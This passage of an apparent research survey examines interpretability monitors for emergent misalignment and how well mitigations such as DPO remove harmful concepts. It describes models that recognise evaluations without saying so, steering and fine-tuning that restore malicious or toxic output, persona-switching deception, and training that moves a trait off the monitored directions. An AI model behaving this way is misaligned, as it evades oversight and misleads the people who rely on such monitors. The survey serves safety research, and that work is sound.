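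A matched experiment makes it less likely that the monitor only detects fine-tuning in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. Safe training also moved the models, and it moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints, and all the missed ones were close to the 6% threshold.

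The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Its main advantage is that reading activations on 115 prompts takes less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The method also depends heavily on calibration. The seven directions come from the original model, but developers must produce and grade misaligned models to learn which changes are dangerous. When Nghiem and colleagues removed nearly all the dangerous examples from the calibration data, the share of missed checkpoints rose to 68%. The most useful traits also differed between models, so a change along the "honesty" direction should not be taken as a measure of honesty.

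A monitor calibrated on well-behaved starting models failed when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not make it comparably reliable. The monitor measures change from the starting point, so it can miss a model that starts misaligned and changes very little but is still dangerous. This seriously limits its use for checking a mitigation.

### Applying a misaligned model's direction to the original

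In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the misaligned model to the original. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, and used the average difference between their activations as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model increased coherent, harmful answers in all six models tested, and by more than the fine-tuning itself did.

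Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the harmful training changed. The original model's later layers could already act on that change, as they could with the false baking fact in the crosscoder experiments, though the model might never reach such a state by itself.

Cao and colleagues used requests that a safe model should refuse, whereas most studies of emergent misalignment use open-ended questions. This also limits the conclusion, because a vector that only weakened refusal would do well on their test without making the model malicious. Steering the original model while it answers harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, would show whether the vector only weakens refusal or changes the model's character more broadly.

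### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Evaluators usually measure this evaluation awareness by checking whether the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

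To study silent recognition of evaluations, Donnelly and colleagues made a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training then suppressed any discussion of tests or the sign in the model's reasoning. The sign's presence or absence labels each answer by whether the model believed it was being evaluated, which is otherwise hard to determine. The sign appeared in less than 1% of answers when the system prompt said there was no evaluation, and much more often on most datasets when the prompt announced one.

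The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared, using tools built on Qwen before this training. One tool, adapted from Hua and colleagues, was the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce real use. Hua and colleagues had made a model organism that adds type hints to Python code during evaluations, and steering it towards "deployment" reduced this behaviour.

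The table shows how well the direction adapted from Hua and colleagues predicted the sign just before the model began to reason, and what happened when Donnelly and colleagues steered the model with that direction.

| Dataset | AUROC (chance = 0.5) | Answers with the sign, no steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.48 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
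| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.93 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

On the first three datasets, the direction still strongly affected the behaviour after the new training, but it was useless for predicting when the organism would produce the sign by itself. The high score on BBH is misleading because prompts in that dataset begin with one of two words, and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

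Other tools did somewhat better. Donnelly and colleagues trained probes on reasoning in which the original model mentioned a test, and the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 over the four datasets. A method that translates activations into likely words reached at most 0.72, and one in which a copy of the model answers questions about an activation reached 0.63. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of several variants. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

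The poor predictions may have a cause other than failed transfer. The organism's sign is most common on questions that look like exam questions. It tends to appear on the same prompts where the original model mentions a test question, but not where that model suspects someone is testing its intentions. The direction adapted from Hua and colleagues comes from explicit statements about evaluation, so it may represent a different concept from the one that controls the sign. Scoring how well the same tools predict the original model's mentions of being tested, on the same prompts, would show whether they worked before the organism's training. If they did, the new training probably caused the failure.

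## Where misaligned concepts are after a mitigation

Suppose a model gives malicious advice, and developers train it until it stops. They then steer the model with a direction for malice that they extracted before this training, and the malicious advice returns. This suggests that the mitigation, meaning any training or editing intended to remove a misaligned behaviour, did not erase the concept of malice, because the layers after the point of steering can evidently still turn the direction into malicious text.

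Misaligned concepts can remain in a model even when a mitigation has worked. A model needs a concept of fraud to summarise a trial or warn a user about a suspicious email, and a concept of villainy to write a thriller. It also needs such concepts to recognise which requests are harmful and refuse them. Developers should expect these concepts to survive, and will usually want them to. The safety risk depends on whether they still influence the model's own answers.

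Steering also does not show that the model would ever activate the direction by itself. In the crosscoder experiments, steering with a latent for false baking advice worked even in a model that had never learned the advice.

### Four possibilities

A mitigation could leave a concept in any of four states. For each state, the table shows how a latent and a steering direction made before the mitigation should behave.

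| State of the concept | Old latent on stories about the concept | Old latent in the assistant's own answers | Adding the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | inactive | inactive | no more effect than a random vector |
| Present but inactive when the model speaks as the assistant | active | inactive | the behaviour returns |
| Active but disconnected from behaviour | active | active | little effect on behaviour |
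| Replaced by a new representation | inactive, or active on different text | inactive, even if some misbehaviour continues | little effect, although a newly extracted direction works |

Researchers can't use the base model's latents and steering directions to tell whether a mitigation erased a concept or replaced it, because in both cases the old latent is inactive and the old direction is ineffective. To find out, they have to look for a new direction in the mitigated model.

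An ablation test is needed to tell whether a latent that is active in the assistant's answers still affects them. If setting the latent to zero changes the answers, the model still uses the concept and the mitigation may be incomplete; otherwise, the concept is disconnected from behaviour. In the re-aligned GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent stayed above its original level, but it may or may not still affect the answers.

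In the same model, a concept may also be inactive on ordinary questions but active on questions that resemble the harmful training data.

### Toxicity after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small, old language model with 24 layers, less toxic. They then compared the model before and after to trace how the training changed its weights.

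Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream x:

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

Neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines how active the neuron is, and a value vector v_i, which the neuron adds to the stream. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values near zero. Keys and values work much like an SAE's encoder rows and decoder columns, but they are the model's own weights.

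To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments from last-layer activations with 94% accuracy. They then took the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. The vectors they inspected raised the probability of swear words and insults, and subtracting just one from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

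The toxic value vectors had barely changed. Like all the model's weights, they had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions. But the toxic neurons were less active, because small changes in earlier layers together consistently shifted the residual stream away from those neurons' keys. Much of the shift came from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, not zero, so a small change to its value vector still reaches the residual stream, with its sign reversed. Over thousands of neurons, these contributions were large enough to change the output.

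Lee and colleagues then undid the mitigation by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. They explain this as enlarging the regions of activation space in which the neurons are active, but multiplying a key k by ten makes the activation about ten times as strong where k · x is positive, without changing where it is positive. The toxic vectors still work after DPO, and the residual stream must still activate them sometimes. But the close match with the score before DPO depends on the factor of ten, and the same change might have made the original GPT-2 far more toxic too.

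In a later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found this explanation incomplete. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. Then, in each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

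The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52–58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes that reduced toxicity into the original models, toxicity fell below the DPO level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. This test is biased towards a large effect because it leaves out the changes that increased toxicity.

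The later results support the claim that the toxic vectors survive, since value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99. But they also show that a monitor limited to the most toxic neurons would miss most of what DPO did. Both papers measure toxicity largely as offensive language, which has a recognisable vocabulary. Training against deception may work differently because it has no such vocabulary.

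### Alignment training can reorganise harmful generation

Nearly unchanged weights might suggest that safety training reorganises nothing. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, argue that it does change how models produce harmful answers, even though jailbreaks still work. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of chat models and scored every weight W by

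I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on the harmful answer. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions.

Removing only 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The models largely kept their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests. Weights identified from requests for malware also contributed to hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different harms share part of the mechanism.

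The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, so recognising harm and producing it depend partly on different weights. This is the closest match to a concept that is active but disconnected from behaviour, although the evidence comes from pruning, not from latents or steering. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the disconnection is easy to reverse.

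Orgad and colleagues found that reducing harmful answers damaged other abilities more in base models than in aligned ones. Across the training stages of OLMo-3, harmful generation became easier to separate from other abilities mainly after preference training. Persona vectors for evil also lost much of their effect at that stage. Orgad and colleagues caution that they cannot fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training. Still, a mitigation may leave a concept's direction intact while changing which weights turn the concept into behaviour. Transfer tests that only reconstruct activations would not detect this change.

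### What erasing a concept would take

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that rewards a model for erasing the distinction between toxic and harmless text. The objective in ordinary preference training does not reward this.

The method starts from prompts with one toxic and one harmless continuation each. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a token's last-layer activation which kind of continuation the token came from. The language model simultaneously learns to make the discriminator fail. Another term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's:

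minimise α · L_retain − (1 − α) · L_discriminator

L_retain measures how far those predictions have moved, L_discriminator is the discriminator's error, and α sets the balance between them. A language model computes its next-token scores directly from the last layer's activations. If the toxic and harmless continuations of a prompt had identical activations there, the model would make identical predictions after both.

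In GPT-2 small, this training reduced toxicity to 0.096 on the kind of text it targeted, compared with 0.151 for DPO. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also report that it was more resistant than earlier methods to fine-tuning meant to restore toxicity. They tested only two sizes of GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter base model.

One of their attacks would be a useful test of whether a concept is still in the model after a mitigation. The attacker averages the change the mitigation made to activations on toxic text, then projects this average change out while the model generates text. This should bring the behaviour back if the mitigation only moved the residual stream away from toxic neurons, as DPO did in GPT-2, but not if the concept is gone.

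Complete erasure is often undesirable in a general assistant, because a model that cannot distinguish toxic from harmless text cannot moderate comments or detect that one person in a conversation is abusing another. The researchers measured usefulness by how well the model predicted Wikipedia text and how closely its continuations matched the originals, which would not reveal this loss. Complete erasure is also difficult to demonstrate. Fooling one small discriminator at the last layer does not prove that the distinction has disappeared from earlier layers, or that a stronger classifier could not find it.

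### Removing a persona during and after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment allows a more direct test, because researchers can find the concept before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) did this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description.

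Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from these differences for each of four domains, including code and sports advice. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the overlap between domains averaged 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The model therefore represented recklessness similarly across unrelated subjects before it had learned any bad advice.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the subspace out of the residual stream at every step. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the projection and 27.5% when Nadaf projected out a random subspace of the same size. Adding the subspace to the original model, before any harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

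The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model while it generated text, misalignment fell by only 36%. The subspace seems necessary for harmful training to create misalignment, but once the misalignment exists, it may also depend on other directions. Nadaf notes that projection at this stage may also just be a weaker intervention.

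Three edits to the weights after training did no better. One subtracted the part of the weight change associated with the subspace, but this part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. Another was meant to remove the disposition to be reckless while keeping the ability to portray a reckless character, but it damaged the ability more than the disposition.

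The third edit projected the subspace out of weights that write to the residual stream. Injecting the subspace afterwards restored misalignment at the same strength as in the unedited model. This is weak evidence that the edit failed, because an injected vector bypasses the weights that the edit changed. Nadaf got better evidence by extracting the subspace again from the edited model. About 97% of it had formed again within the space that the edit was supposed to clear.

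Despite these failures, a different edit might still work. All three edits used the same method of translating the subspace into weights, and Nadaf had not tried editing the weight directions where the harmful training was most concentrated. Nadaf also evaluated the edits by the probabilities the edited models gave to prepared good and bad answers, not by answers the models wrote.

Projecting out the subspace during training worked as prevention, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Its rate of giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 90% to zero. The model could still learn from harmless data under the same projection, but it may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser at all. Nadaf did not test whether it could still portray one in fiction.

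When Orgad and colleagues pruned a small set of weights before harmful fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned on other subjects. This suggests that the narrow skill and the broad misalignment can be separated. Their method and models differ from Nadaf's, so the two results do not conflict.

The experiments also cannot show that the subspace comes from pre-training, because Nadaf extracted it from an already aligned model. The subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the model's usual assistant character (average cosine 0.57). Removing this overlap did not change the main result, but alignment training could still have created or sharpened the subspace. All the evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by one method.

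The clearest hints that a concept's representation can be replaced come from attempts to penalise it during training. Nadaf cites 2025 work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in which a penalty on trait directions failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf also cites a 2026 paper by Ustaomeroglu and Qu in which misalignment returned during a second pass through the data despite a penalty on misalignment latents. Nadaf's complete projection did not have this problem. A penalty pushes training away from the penalised directions. If training can produce the same behaviour through other directions, an old dictionary may suggest that the mitigation worked when the dictionary is least useful for checking it.

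### Selecting among characters from pre-training

According to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one character from pre-training, the Assistant. This offers a general explanation of why old directions survive. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites the successful transfer of SAEs as evidence, since transfer suggests that a language model uses the same concepts before and after post-training. It also cites GPT-4o's toxic persona latent and an "Assistant axis" that already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

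If this is right, most mitigations should leave a misaligned concept present but inactive when the model speaks as the Assistant. The model can still portray a villain but no longer gives the Assistant a villain's traits. A jailbreak or further training could give the Assistant those traits again. This would explain why a few thousand examples of bad advice can make a model broadly malicious, and why a small amount of good training can reverse it.

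However, SAE transfer is weaker evidence for persona selection than it first appears, because a dictionary should transfer after any training that changes the activations only slightly, whether or not the training selects a character. SAEs from base Mistral also transferred to a version trained on mathematics, which was not meant to change the model's character. Persona latents are more specific evidence because they connect a character in pre-training text with a change in the Assistant's behaviour.

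Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features, even if new ones were common and important. Relying on a base model's dictionary makes this worse because the dictionary lacks latents for new directions. The easily interpreted chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B are mild evidence against this worry, though the crosscoder that found them missed much of what chat training changed.

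The Assistant is also not fully separate from the other characters the model writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it was given, outside any conversation, the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax. A mitigation can therefore affect text that the model does not write as the Assistant. If an old latent is less active in stories after a mitigation, the concept may have been partly erased, or the Assistant's habits may have spread to other kinds of writing.

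Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain, and they describe how a model could deceive users without simulating a deceptive persona. In their example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would not be lying, so a latent for deception might stay inactive even though the system as a whole misleads the user. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make models less dependent on characters from pre-training.

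### What steering a mitigated model can show

In Nadaf's experiment, the original model normally gave no misaligned answers, but at the highest steering dose that still gave coherent answers, it was more misaligned than the model that had received the harmful training. A healthy model can therefore be easy to steer towards misalignment, as can a badly mitigated one.

If an old direction makes a mitigated model malicious, the mitigation may still have worked. The natural comparison is with the same model before the harmful training, steered in the same way. If both need the same steering strength to become malicious, the result gives no reason to think that the mitigation left any of the harmful training behind. If the mitigated model needs less, some of the harmful training has probably survived. If it needs more, that suggests the mitigation made the concept harder to reach than it was originally.

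Even a reduced steering dose would not show that the model has a malicious goal. Some pruned models could explain the danger of a request without fulfilling it, so knowledge about harm can remain in a model that does not act on it. To show that a misaligned goal remains, researchers would need evidence that the model's behaviour favours the same outcome across different situations without steering, and that ablating the concept weakens this tendency.

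The largest gap in the evidence is that most transfer tests compare a base model with an ordinary chat model, which never had the misaligned behaviour that a mitigation would remove. These tests show that post-training usually preserves concepts, but not what happens when developers train a misaligned behaviour in and then train it out. The re-aligned GPT-4o is one of the few models that went through both steps, but its misalignment was recent and came from a few thousand examples. A behaviour that developed over long reinforcement learning might be harder to locate with the base model's sparse autoencoder.

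### Reusing old dictionaries in an audit

An auditor with a dictionary from before the mitigation should, where possible, run it on the same text in the original, misaligned and mitigated versions of the model. A fraud latent that is equally active on news reports in all three is no cause for concern. But if a latent became more active in the misaligned model's answers and its activity has only partly fallen since, it is worth testing by ablation.

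Inactive latents are harder to interpret. The auditor should check how well the dictionary reconstructs activations just before and at the start of an answer, because a new representation could be hidden in the reconstruction error. Extracting a new direction from the mitigated model, using the same prompts as for the old one, would also help. If the new direction changes behaviour and the old one does not, the concept has probably moved, and the old dictionary is no longer a reliable monitor for it.

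The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of latents. Nadaf found that one edited model again favoured misaligned answers when given a trigger prompt. He also cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that after common mitigations, emergent misalignment could still appear in particular contexts. An audit should therefore include prompts that resemble the original harmful training data, even if the model behaves well on general questions.

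If a model became misaligned during its main post-training, there may be no aligned version to compare it with. The base model is available, but it differs from the suspect model in everything that post-training changed, so a latent that is more active in the suspect model could reflect ordinary chat behaviour. Comparing checkpoints saved throughout post-training would leave fewer differences to account for. Developers should keep the latents they use for auditing out of the training objective, since penalising them could teach the model to produce the same behaviour without activating them.
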